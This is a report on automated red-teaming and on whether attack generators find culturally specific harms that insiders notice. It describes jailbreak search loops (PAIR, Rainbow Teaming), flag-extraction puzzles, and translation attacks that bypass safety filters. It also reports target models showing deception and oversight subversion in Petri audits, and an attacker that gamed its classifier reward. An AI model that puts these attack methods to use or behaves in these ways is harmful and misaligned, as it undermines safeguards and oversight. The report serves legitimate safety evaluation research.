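# Can automated red-teamers find the harms that only insiders notice?

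## What does it mean for a harm to be visible only to insiders?

Red teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour, preferably before the public uses it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to American wargames in which part of the American force played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term for attacks on their own systems, and AI developers took it from them.

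In AI, red-teaming now usually means something narrower. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024, the Georgetown University think tank CSET (2024) found that most people used "AI red-teaming" to mean sending prompts to a model and examining its responses. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how such an exercise normally runs. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyses the results so that developers can fix the faults and test later models. The results depend heavily on who is in the group, because testers will not report something they do not know is offensive.

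### Attackers, target models and judges

Every test of this kind involves three roles. An attacker writes a prompt. The target model, the system under test, answers with text or an image. A judge then decides whether the answer is harmful. When people test by hand, the same person often attacks and judges, so the two roles are easy to mistake for one.

Automation separates writing prompts from grading outputs. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of arrangements, from people typing prompts to AI models generating them while classifiers (programs that sort outputs into categories) grade the results. Many exercises mix the two. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from human testers, had GPT-4 produce many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote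 the ones that broke its policy. Both models are old now, but the example is still instructive because people supplied the ideas while GPT-4 supplied the volume and the grading.

In this report, an insider is someone who knows a community, language, condition or occupation from within, not an employee of an AI company. Being an insider on one subject gives a person no special standing on others. For example, working as a nurse gives someone inside knowledge of hospital wards but not of Pidgin.

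A crowdworker is a tester whom organisers recruit from an open online pool, without regard to membership of any community. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), for example, describes an open contest with a public leaderboard, in which people submitted "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which looked harmless but led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. A crowdworker may happen to be an insider to some community, but the organiser did not choose them for that reason and may never learn of it. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, sort human testers by pay, expertise and relation to the organiser, and place affected communities among the unpaid volunteers, separate from the hired experts.

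The other two kinds of tester are programs. An attack generator, or automated red-teamer, writes and refines test prompts with little or no human input, usually with a language model. Google DeepMind introduced the approach in February 2022, according to Singh and colleagues. A persona-driven model is a language model given a description of a person, such as a market trader in Kano who speaks Hausa and Pidgin, and told to write or judge as that person would. The description is meant to bring out knowledge that the model has absorbed but would not otherwise use.

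### Obscure, unrecorded and hard to put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but has not stated, or cannot fully state. Michael Polanyi coined the term, and philosophers still disagree about how much of this knowledge can be put into words. For example, a native speaker can tell that a remark is rude before finding a rule that it breaks, and may never find one.

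Harms described as "visible only to insiders" can need quite different remedies, because people often use the phrase for anything that outsiders happen not to know. Some of this knowledge is published but obscure. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators in India, Nigeria and Ghana, reports that participants flagged pictures of peacocks as pets in India because keeping them breaks local law. Knowledge of a statute is explicit, not tacit. The text may well have been in a language model's training data, and an outsider could look it up in a minute but has no reason to.

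Insiders also know things that they could easily explain if asked, but that nobody has recorded. A student in the Indian state of Karnataka objected to an image of a monitor lizard inside a house, explaining that people believe it is very bad when one enters the home. This belief may already have been written down somewhere, but much household lore never is. Such knowledge is tacit only until somebody asks about it. Once the student had typed the explanation into a form and the researchers had published the annotations, it could be used to train the next model.

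Interviews and questionnaires help less when people cannot fully describe what they know. Students in Ghana complained that pictures of fufu, a starchy dough, got its texture and presentation wrong. Someone who grew up eating fufu can presumably see this at once, but it is much harder to describe the right texture precisely enough for a stranger to sort good pictures from bad ones. A machine might still learn the difference from photographs, even without such a description. But the claim that only an insider could catch the error is far more plausible for the dough than for the peacock, and anyone who argues that automated testing must fail should specify which kind of knowledge they mean.

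### The cat's eye

Before the main data collection in the same study, the researchers ran workshops at their partner universities, including one in the northern Nigerian city of Kano. They encouraged students to write prompts around local metaphors and symbols that an image generator might misread. In Nigeria, a prompt in Pidgin, the English-based creole spoken across the country, produced an image of a cat's eye. Some participants flagged it as harmful because of a cultural association between cats and witchcraft.

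Rastogi and colleagues describe the incident in one sentence, without quoting the prompt or naming the model that generated the picture. The study's testing interface offered seven image generators, including Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, all now old. No crowdworker or attack generator tried the same prompt for comparison. The case can therefore illustrate how testers might miss a harm, but it is not evidence of how often they do, or even that an outsider would have missed this one.

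For a team of testers to find such a harm deliberately, somebody has to do three things:

- Conceive of it: have the idea that a picture of a cat could be harmful because of what cats stand for.
- Provoke it: write a prompt that makes the target model produce such a picture.
- Recognise it: look at the picture and see that it is harmful.

A tester can provoke a harm without having thought of it, and then fail to recognise it. Imagine a tester in Oslo who works from a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories fixed before testing starts. The list might be like the form that the Nigerian students filled in, which offered four named categories (sexual content, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment) and a box for anything else. Nothing on that list would make the tester think of cats, so the harm never occurs to them. They may still send a few innocent prompts in Pidgin, perhaps to see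 how well the model handles the language, and one of them may return the cat's eye. The tester has then provoked the harm by accident, but doesn't recognise it and logs the picture of an eye as "safe".

By contrast, an older resident of Kano who has never used an image generator could describe the belief and would object to the picture on sight, but might not know how to get a model to draw it, especially with a prompt that gets past a safety filter. Developers who want this person's knowledge have to combine it with the prompting skill of another person or a program.

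Insiders can also recognise a harm that they had not thought of beforehand. Nothing in the published account indicates that the students were aiming at witchcraft when they wrote the prompt, and the image may have surprised them. Someone who would never have listed "cats" as a possible harm may still recoil at a picture of one, so a researcher who asks insiders for a list without showing them any outputs will miss the harms they would have recognised only on sight.

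The knowledge in this example may be only partly confined to insiders. European folklore also links cats with witches, and language models train on so many texts containing the link that they would name the cat among the first animals people connect with witchcraft. The students in Kano were able to state the association, so it is not tacit in the strong sense. An outsider is more likely not to know that an eye is enough without a witch in the picture, and that a viewer might take it as a threat rather than a Halloween decoration. If anything about the cat's eye is tacit in the strong sense, it is how little is needed for it to seem threatening.

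It is also debatable whether the picture is harmful, since only some of the participants flagged it. Singh and colleagues raise the general question of who gets to define problematic behaviour in a model, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond when local norms differ from those in a standard safety taxonomy. A ban on cats' eyes would be absurd in most places, perhaps even in Kano. But a developer can't weigh that decision until somebody reports the problem, so it makes sense to ask who would report it before asking what to do about it.

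### Strong at one step, weak at another

Some measurements show that testers can provoke a harm that an automated judge fails to recognise. Rastogi and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2, an automated safety classifier for images, on the pictures that their participants had flagged as harmful, and it passed 55.5% of them. If it had been the judge, more than half of the harms that the participants reported would have been discarded. However, the classifier scored images only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it could hardly have flagged a cat's eye, whatever it had learned about Nigeria. The participants' flags are also judgements and not a gold standard, though university staff checked them. Developers often sum up a round of testing by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts whose output the judge calls harmful. Each harm that the judge misses goes uncounted, which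 lowers the rate and makes the system look safer.

Programs can be very good at provoking harms. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an announcement from July, describes an automated attacker trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as emails or web pages to hijack a model that reads them. It reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and there is little reason to think that people will regain the lead. But the scenarios came with their goals already set, so neither the attacker nor the human testers had to think of a new kind of harm or decide whether an ambiguous output was one. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence of how well programs conceive of harms or recognise them.

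CSET identified these two steps in 2024. Its observers at DEF CON approved of software that automates the tedious parts of testing, such as sending the same prompt many times to see how often it fails. They also pointed out that such software could not decide which flaws to test for, and that judging what counts as a failure was still deeply subjective. At that year's contest, human judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand. The tools the observers discussed, Inspect and PyRIT, were frameworks for running tests. Today's language models can propose harms as well as test for them, but whether they propose the ones that insiders would is an empirical question.

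### The case for taking people out

The question is pressing because developers have good reasons to automate. Zhang and colleagues list three that recur in the literature. Automated testing is cheaper and faster, it spares people distressing material, and it scales across many systems. For the study that produced the cat's eye, each university was to recruit up to 200 students and 15 staff for twelve weeks to write 5,000 prompts. A language model can write that many in hours. OpenAI's July announcement likewise describes human red teaming "alone" as "difficult to scale". OpenAI still intends to use human and third-party testers alongside its automated attacker, but the pressure to reduce the human share of the work is clear.

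The more sympathetic reason is to spare people distress. Pendse and colleagues collect reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers. They argue that the work can be worse than content moderation in one respect, because the tester has to play the malicious part and help create the material, while a moderator only looks at it. The evidence is mixed. Much of it comes from interviews and press accounts, and the red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. But in Punjab, where the organisers of the image study had budgeted for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used one.

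The burden may also fall most heavily on the people whose knowledge is hardest to replace. An insider who can recognise a slur against a community is quite likely to be one of its targets. Ahmad and colleagues consider psychological harm an especially serious concern for testers from marginalised groups. Zhang and colleagues note that these testers may carry a disproportionate load when organisers expect them to represent their own lived experience.

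Zhang and colleagues nevertheless want automation to support human testers, not replace them, and they cite social media as a warning. Companies automated content moderation for much the same reasons, and the systems took down pictures of women breastfeeding while Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Those systems were far cruder than current language models, so the parallel is suggestive at best. Still, it points to a problem with the humane argument for automation. An attack generator spares people from acting as attackers, but somebody must still look at what the target model produces. To spare them that as well, a developer has to automate the judge, but the students in Kano found the harm by looking at the picture themselves.

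## How does an automated red-teamer decide what to look for?

An attack generator needs some guide to what counts as harm from the start, so that it can distinguish successful prompts from failed ones. Developers can supply this through example prompts, a harm taxonomy, a written instruction, or the judge that scores the answers. Most systems use several of these, and people write or choose nearly all of them.

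### Refining a prompt against a score

The simplest design sets one language model to attack another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe PAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. A person first writes down an objective, which is one specific harmful thing that the target model should say. Then a loop begins:

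1. The attacker, a language model, writes a prompt aimed at the objective.
2. The target model answers.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and scores them 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else.
4. After a 0, the attacker gets back the prompt, the answer and the score, assesses what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

The loop ends at the first success or after a set number of rounds. Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel, each for up to three rounds, so PAIR sent at most 90 prompts per objective. It succeeded on 88% of objectives against Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2, all of which are now old models.

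PAIR searches only for ways to achieve the objective it is given. Chao and colleagues took their 100 objectives from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench, which lists ten behaviours in each of ten broad categories, such as physical harm and disinformation. PAIR may find a phrasing that no person would have tried, but only for a request that somebody has already written, so whoever compiles the list decides which harms it looks for.

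The judge applies another definition of harm. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge, and in their own trial it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts identified. When the judge misses a harmful answer and scores it 0, the loop counts the attack as a failure and the attacker tries something else.

### Filling in a grid

PAIR's variety comes entirely from the list of objectives. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid to make the program spread its own search. Each row is a risk category, such as "Criminal Planning" or "Self-Harm", and each column is an attack style, such as "Role Play" or "Misspellings". There are ten of each, and each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

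A language model writes the first prompts from the risk categories. After that, the program repeatedly picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell to move it to. The language model, now acting as the "mutator", rewrites the prompt to suit the new category and then again to suit the new style. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in that cell. The program keeps whichever of the two prompts drew the more unsafe answer.

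Moving prompts between cells helps because a trick that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. In tests on small, older models, GPT-4 judged that after 2,000 rounds about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

A grid can broaden a search as well as confine it. Samvelyan and colleagues choose a cell of the grid before the mutator writes anything, partly because a mutator left to itself "could otherwise neglect entire categories". A language model with no list might therefore explore less than one with a mediocre list. But people chose the grid's rows, by expanding the taxonomy behind Llama Guard. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are "pre-defined and fixed", and leave automatic discovery of new ones to future work.

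*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts instead of adding cells to the grid. It keeps every prompt whose answer the judge rates as unsafe with a probability above 0.6. Against Ministral-8B it produced 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The risk categories still came from Llama Guard's taxonomy, and the starting prompts came from six existing benchmark datasets. It is unclear how much variety the extra prompts added, because Dang and colleagues measured variety of wording only in a version that kept one prompt per cell, where it was about the same as in Rainbow Teaming.

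### The missing row

Suppose a developer is testing a chatbot that writes bedtime stories for families in northern Nigeria. The red-teaming program's grid has three risk categories and two attack styles, and the program spreads 600 attempts evenly across the six cells. The chatbot could write a story in which a cat watches a newborn through the night, which some parents in Kano might read as a story about witchcraft, but none of the risk categories covers that.

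| Kind of harm | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100 attempts | 100 attempts |
| Fraud | 100 attempts | 100 attempts |
| Self-harm | 100 attempts | 100 attempts |
| Frightening local symbols (not in the grid) | 0 | 0 |

With ten times the computing budget, the red-teamer would make 1,000 attempts in each of the six cells but still none in the missing bottom row. A more skilful attacker would succeed more often in the existing rows, but that wouldn't fill the missing one.

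The developer would also see perfect coverage, because Samvelyan and colleagues define coverage as the share of cells that are not empty, and all six are full. In their experiment with trivia questions, coverage reached 97%. If coverage instead means the share of distinct harms found, and these four kinds are the only ones, the program can deliberately reach only three of the four. Its records contain no sign of the fourth, and it is hard to estimate how much a test has missed.

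The cat could still turn up by accident, perhaps in answer to a misspelled request for a violent story. Rainbow Teaming would then keep the prompt only if the judge rated the cat more unsafe than the violent story already in that cell. Rainbow Teaming also uses Llama Guard, alongside GPT-4, to count successes. Llama Guard counts an answer as a success only if it violates the category of its row, so it would count the cat as a failed attempt at violence.

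Anyone who knows that a row is missing can easily add it. Some newer generators have the mutator write as a persona, which may bring in new subject matter, but a fixed grid still determines which category each prompt must fit. The more direct remedy is to have a language model write the rows.

### Letting a model set the goals

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the work between two language models. One proposes goals, and the other learns to achieve them through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which outputs earn a score and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well.

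To get goals for prompt injections, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo a couple of examples, one of which was to make the target tell users they had won a car, and asked for 200 more. For unsafe content, a model converted attacks written by human red-teamers, from an Anthropic dataset, into 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals, so people had conceived of the harms and the model only restated them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an intermediate case, in which a person sets the aim of finding illicit advice and GPT-4 Turbo can brainstorm specific examples such as "how to steal a car".

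For each goal, the model also writes a criterion, which becomes a yes-or-no question for an automated grader. The attacker then trains against GPT-4 Turbo, and its reward is a product:

reward = success × closeness to an example attack × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

The attacker makes several attempts at each goal. It is rewarded for closeness only on the first attempt, then for difference on the later ones. Without some pressure to vary its attempts, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to find one trick and repeat it. One attacker trained only on a general harm score and a length penalty succeeded 96% of the time, but its prompts were almost identical.

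The researchers give the attacker a higher reward when the style of an attack is new, even if the request is old. They turn each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the part associated with the goals, and compare the remainder with earlier attacks. This makes sense if the list of goals already provides the variety of harms, but it gives the attacker no extra reward for making a request that isn't on the list.

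For unsafe content, "success" is the average of two scores: the grader's score on the specific criterion, and a rating from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for unsafe content. If the goal is the story about the cat, an answer that fully meets it but that the classifier rates as harmless scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A gory answer with no cat, which the classifier rates as certainly unsafe, also scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The attacker can therefore score just as well by ignoring the goal, and it can use the same trick for producing gore on every other goal on the list.

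Something much like this happened in the experiment. The full method succeeded in 79% of attempts when judged by the Moderation API, but the versions that trained over several attempts succeeded in about 3% when judged by the specific criteria. Beutel and colleagues report that the attacker often ended up optimising for the general classifier and largely ignoring its assigned goal. This did not happen with prompt injections, where the specific criterion was the only measure of success, so a developer can avoid the problem by dropping the general classifier. The method then depends entirely on whether the grader can answer a narrow question about an unfamiliar harm.

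A generator that proposes its own categories isn't limited to a fixed list, and the gain could be large. Current models can draw on far more information than GPT-4 Turbo could, and a developer who asked one about taboos in Hausa-speaking households might well get an answer that included cats. But the developer has to think of asking about taboos, or the model has to bring them up unprompted. The attacker must then pursue the idea and the judge must reward it. We can't infer from the design of these systems how often models propose the harms that community members report, so we need to compare the two directly.

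### Agents that write their own scenarios

Auditing agents, which came into wide use in 2025, come closest to open-ended search. They invent situations, play the user, simulate the software tools that the target model calls, and adapt as the conversation develops. Anthropic released one named Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every one of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. Petri is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute.

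Petri starts from seed instructions, in which a researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate. An auditor model then plans and runs the conversation, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Petri* reports that the first published run, which used 111 seeds on 14 target models, brought out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now offers more than 170 ready-made seeds.

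The seed and the judge each introduce an idea of what counts as harm. The judge scores transcripts on 19 dimensions, according to *Core Concepts*, a page of the tool's documentation. An agent testing for flattery may well find something else, and Petri's makers intend it to surface unexpected behavior. If the behavior fits one of the dimensions, its score will stand out. Otherwise, somebody has to notice it while reading the transcript.

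Developers also have reasons to keep agents close to their seeds. A grading scheme in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allows reasonable creative choices, but gives its lowest marks to an auditor that ignores the seed or does something fundamentally different. This suits a researcher measuring how often a model flatters people, but it would also penalise an auditor that abandoned the flattery test to follow up a strange remark about cats.

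Other agents depend on people similarly. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which tests a shopping assistant, a person states the persona, the product and the kinds of failure to target before an agent suggests any probes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that takes one behaviour specified by a researcher, writes many scenarios around it, and measures how often the behaviour appears. The researchers used it to generate political questions from a single definition of bias and found that the results depended on which model wrote them. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Adding politically charged examples pushed the questions towards both extremes.

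Small additions to an automated red-teamer's instructions can greatly change its results. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. One behaviour they tested for was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When they gave the auditor records of the target's performance on a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract, the reward-hacking score rose in all four auditor-target pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The abstract alone produced most of the increase.

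The auditors apparently gained more from a paragraph by people who had thought hard about the behaviour than from evidence of how the target behaved. The result is fragile, since the increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the same behaviour differently, and they found no consistent effect for flattery or for compliance with harmful instructions. A paragraph from someone in Kano might redirect an auditor just as easily, but Slater and colleagues did not test this.

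### How much do the instructions matter?

The fullest evidence on this comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which began by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which their instructions differed. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined every category of harm and others never specified what would count as harmful, so two teams could test the same system for the same harm with very different instructions.

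The researchers then varied the instructions and kept the attacker the same. They took five templates written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each template for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the domain, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making a particular poison.

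The attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR. The targets were three Mistral models, GLM-4.7-Flash itself and a compressed version of GLM-5.2. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad domain named | 18.3% |
| Subdomain named | 16.1% |
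| Specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The dip in the middle of the granularity results appeared only for psychological harm. For autonomy and physical harm, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. Against GLM-5.2, attacks targeting physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the domain, and about 5% at the two narrower levels. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals, while a vaguer request can avoid them.

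Instruction length was the strongest predictor. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful material, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. Examples may help because the attacker can imitate them, whereas a formal definition may make the model more cautious.

These explanations are guesses, and the evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on granularity. The researchers assigned the domain and granularity but only recorded the other properties afterwards. Each template either contained examples or did not, so testing the effect of examples meant comparing some of the five source documents with the rest, and those documents differ in many other ways. The effect of definitions was also only just statistically significant. However, the main patterns held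 when an unnamed frontier model replaced the original attacker and when it was the target.

What a tester was told to look for had a moderate effect on whether attacks succeeded, nearly as large as the effect of which of these models was tested. Changing the risk domain typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. All the factors in the statistical analysis together explained about a tenth of the variation in outcomes, so neither factor largely determined whether a particular attack would work.

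Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The argument is sound, but it goes further than their measurements. Each of the 45 sets of instructions named a harm from an existing taxonomy, and the researchers counted how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm came up. They showed that wording changes how readily an attacker provokes harms people have already named. To find out whether wording also changes which unnamed harms appear, somebody would have to sort the successful answers by kind, because attack success rate counts a hundred answers about the same poison for more than one about the poison and one about the cat.

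## How can one measure what a group of testers has missed?

Programs usually beat people in contests that count successful attacks. One such contest took place on Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode sets puzzles for attackers. In a typical puzzle, a language model holds a secret text, the "flag", and a user wins by getting the model to reveal it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 of these puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025.

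Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program. The researchers classified the sessions as manual or automated, using simple rules, a statistical classifier and two language models. They then checked whether each user eventually solved each puzzle. Users who automated at least some of their attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

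In every "automated" case, a person had decided to use a program. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the same person also worked on the puzzle by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Users chose their own method, so those who automated may have been more skilled or more persistent. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions.

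People did clearly better on four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Success by hand | Success with automation | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | Draw out protected knowledge | 33% | 27% | 2% |
| librarian | Reach protected database contents | 41% | 25% | 5% |
| squeeze2 | Get the flag despite a limit on output length | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| squeeze3 | Get the flag despite a limit on output length | 9% | 0% | 2% |

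The automated figures come from very few users, about four for librarian and two for squeeze3. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people sometimes do better than automation on puzzles that call for creative reasoning. But half of the users who used automation solved popcorn, a database puzzle much like librarian, while none of the handful who worked by hand did.

In one automated session on the puzzle popcorn, the 614th prompt succeeded by misspelling the name of the hidden table, "concessions", as "confessions". On another puzzle, a person extracted the flag on the twelfth attempt by asking for the answer to a riddle. Both attackers knew what they were looking for, and the website could confirm that they had found it. Neither had to think of a harm or recognise one, so Crucible measures how well attackers search for a known target rather than whether they can discover new harms. Its target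 models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, are old, and today's attack generators would probably outperform people by a wider margin.

### Harms outside the test

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that such results don't show that human testers are becoming dispensable, though some people conclude that they do. Every benchmark has a threat model, meaning the set of harms, attacks and circumstances that it tests. A better attacker only searches that set more thoroughly. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population the test's designers had in mind and the population that uses the system.

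Medicine has a precedent in the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, researchers reported that it read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Repeating the calibration on more light-skinned people would not have exposed the problem, because the calibration was sound for them.

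Gaikwad proposes scoring red teaming on two axes. The first measures how efficiently testers search the threat model they are given, which Gaikwad considers a job for automation. The second, "threat-model expansion", measures how fast they identify categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. Expansion is harder to score, because somebody must decide whether a harm belongs to a new category or an existing one.

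Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

1. An automated attacker confined to an English-centred taxonomy finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do.
2. The harms that escape English benchmarks turn out to fall at random across languages and jurisdictions.
3. Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and absorbs harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

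The third result matters because developers also learn about harms after release. Gaikwad accepts that this makes up for much of what testers miss, but notes that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. They are unlikely to include a family in Kano whose child is frightened by a chatbot's story.

The first result concerns an attacker confined to a taxonomy, but a developer can now ask a frontier model to write a new taxonomy for northern Nigeria. If the model listed what insiders would report, Gaikwad's argument would still formally hold, but the practical case for recruiting insiders would be much weaker. A more useful test would therefore let the program propose its own categories.

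Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on the second result, using a model to translate 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small and now old, and a small version of Llama Guard judged the answers. Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests because they tested ability more than safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones.

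On the remaining 75 requests, the classifier found no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages, with between five and eight in each. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and acknowledges that it cannot distinguish weak safety training from bad translation or classifier errors. For example, no Yoruba speaker has checked the six answers behind the highest Yoruba figure. The statistical test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages.

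Even if every label is right, the experiment found new leaks in old categories rather than a missing category, because all of the requests came from an English list. It used no insiders and took about two hours on a laptop. The result supports the claim that English-only testing misses failures, but it gives no evidence that a program couldn't find them once somebody adds the languages.

### What the usual scores count

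To score expansion, researchers would have to count distinct harms. Most published scores count something easier.

Attack success rate is the most common measure, and it depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers often count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered prompts to an old model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, the success rate reached 83% with no attack method.

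The judge can distort the comparison further. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of harms the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose insiders and an attack generator both succeed with half of their prompts. The judge never raises a false alarm, but it catches 90% of the generator's harms and only 40% of the insiders'. The generator then scores 45% and the insiders 20%, although they did equally well.

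Other scores measure the variety of the prompts. Self-BLEU measures how many words or short phrases each prompt shares with the others in the set. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) subtracts Self-BLEU on single words from 1 to get a diversity score. Embedding distance measures how much the prompts differ in meaning by comparing lists of numbers that represent those meanings. A generator that only rephrases a request can get a good Self-BLEU score, but the embedding distances between its prompts should be small.

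In practice, both can fail to detect that a generator's prompts keep returning to one subject. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows prompts from two earlier generators that attacked GPT-4o. The first kept writing about hackers and the second about assassins. The second scored 20.9 for variety of wording, close to the 21.9 scored by the paper's own system, but only 1.1 for variety of topic, compared with 13.9 for the paper's system.

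They also compared sets of prompts whose variety they already knew:

| Set of prompts | Embedding distance (× 100) | Topic score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Many topics in one template | 20.9 | 15.2 |
| Economic harm only, in many templates | 49.7 | 5.3 |

The embedding distance rated the set with a single topic as more than twice as varied as the other set. The same happened with prompts about malware, though the effect was much weaker for health advice. The topic score ranked the sets correctly, but it is computed from the outputs of Llama Guard, which was trained to sort harms into preset categories, so it may well place a frightening cat and a harmless one in the same spot.

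An attacker's success rate can also rise while its attacks become less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack a small defending model and rewarded it only for success. By the end of three runs, its success rate against the original defender had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points, while the variety of its attacks on each goal had fallen to about 62% of its starting level. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen improvement and missed the loss of variety.

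Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) measure cultural variety more directly in *From Seed to Harvest*. They had four language models expand 1,000 human-written prompts from the Adversarial Nibbler contest into 27,650. The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, and the entropy of the place names rose from 5.28 to 7.48. Entropy is higher when there are more places and the mentions are spread more evenly among them. In bits, these values are equivalent to about 39 and 179 places mentioned equally often.

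The increase is real, but the new set is also about 28 times larger, and one of the seven strategies the researchers gave the models was to swap one place name for another. A program can put "Kano" into a prompt without any information about what a resident of Kano would object to. The measure therefore captures where the prompts are set but not whether they bring up harms that matter there.

The remaining approach is to check findings against a list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by counting how many of six threat categories an attacker triggered. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses a much more detailed grid of targets and techniques, drawn from 932 security studies, and finds that three main benchmarks together fill at most a quarter of it. Such lists are useful for identifying missed attacks, but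 only those that somebody has already published.

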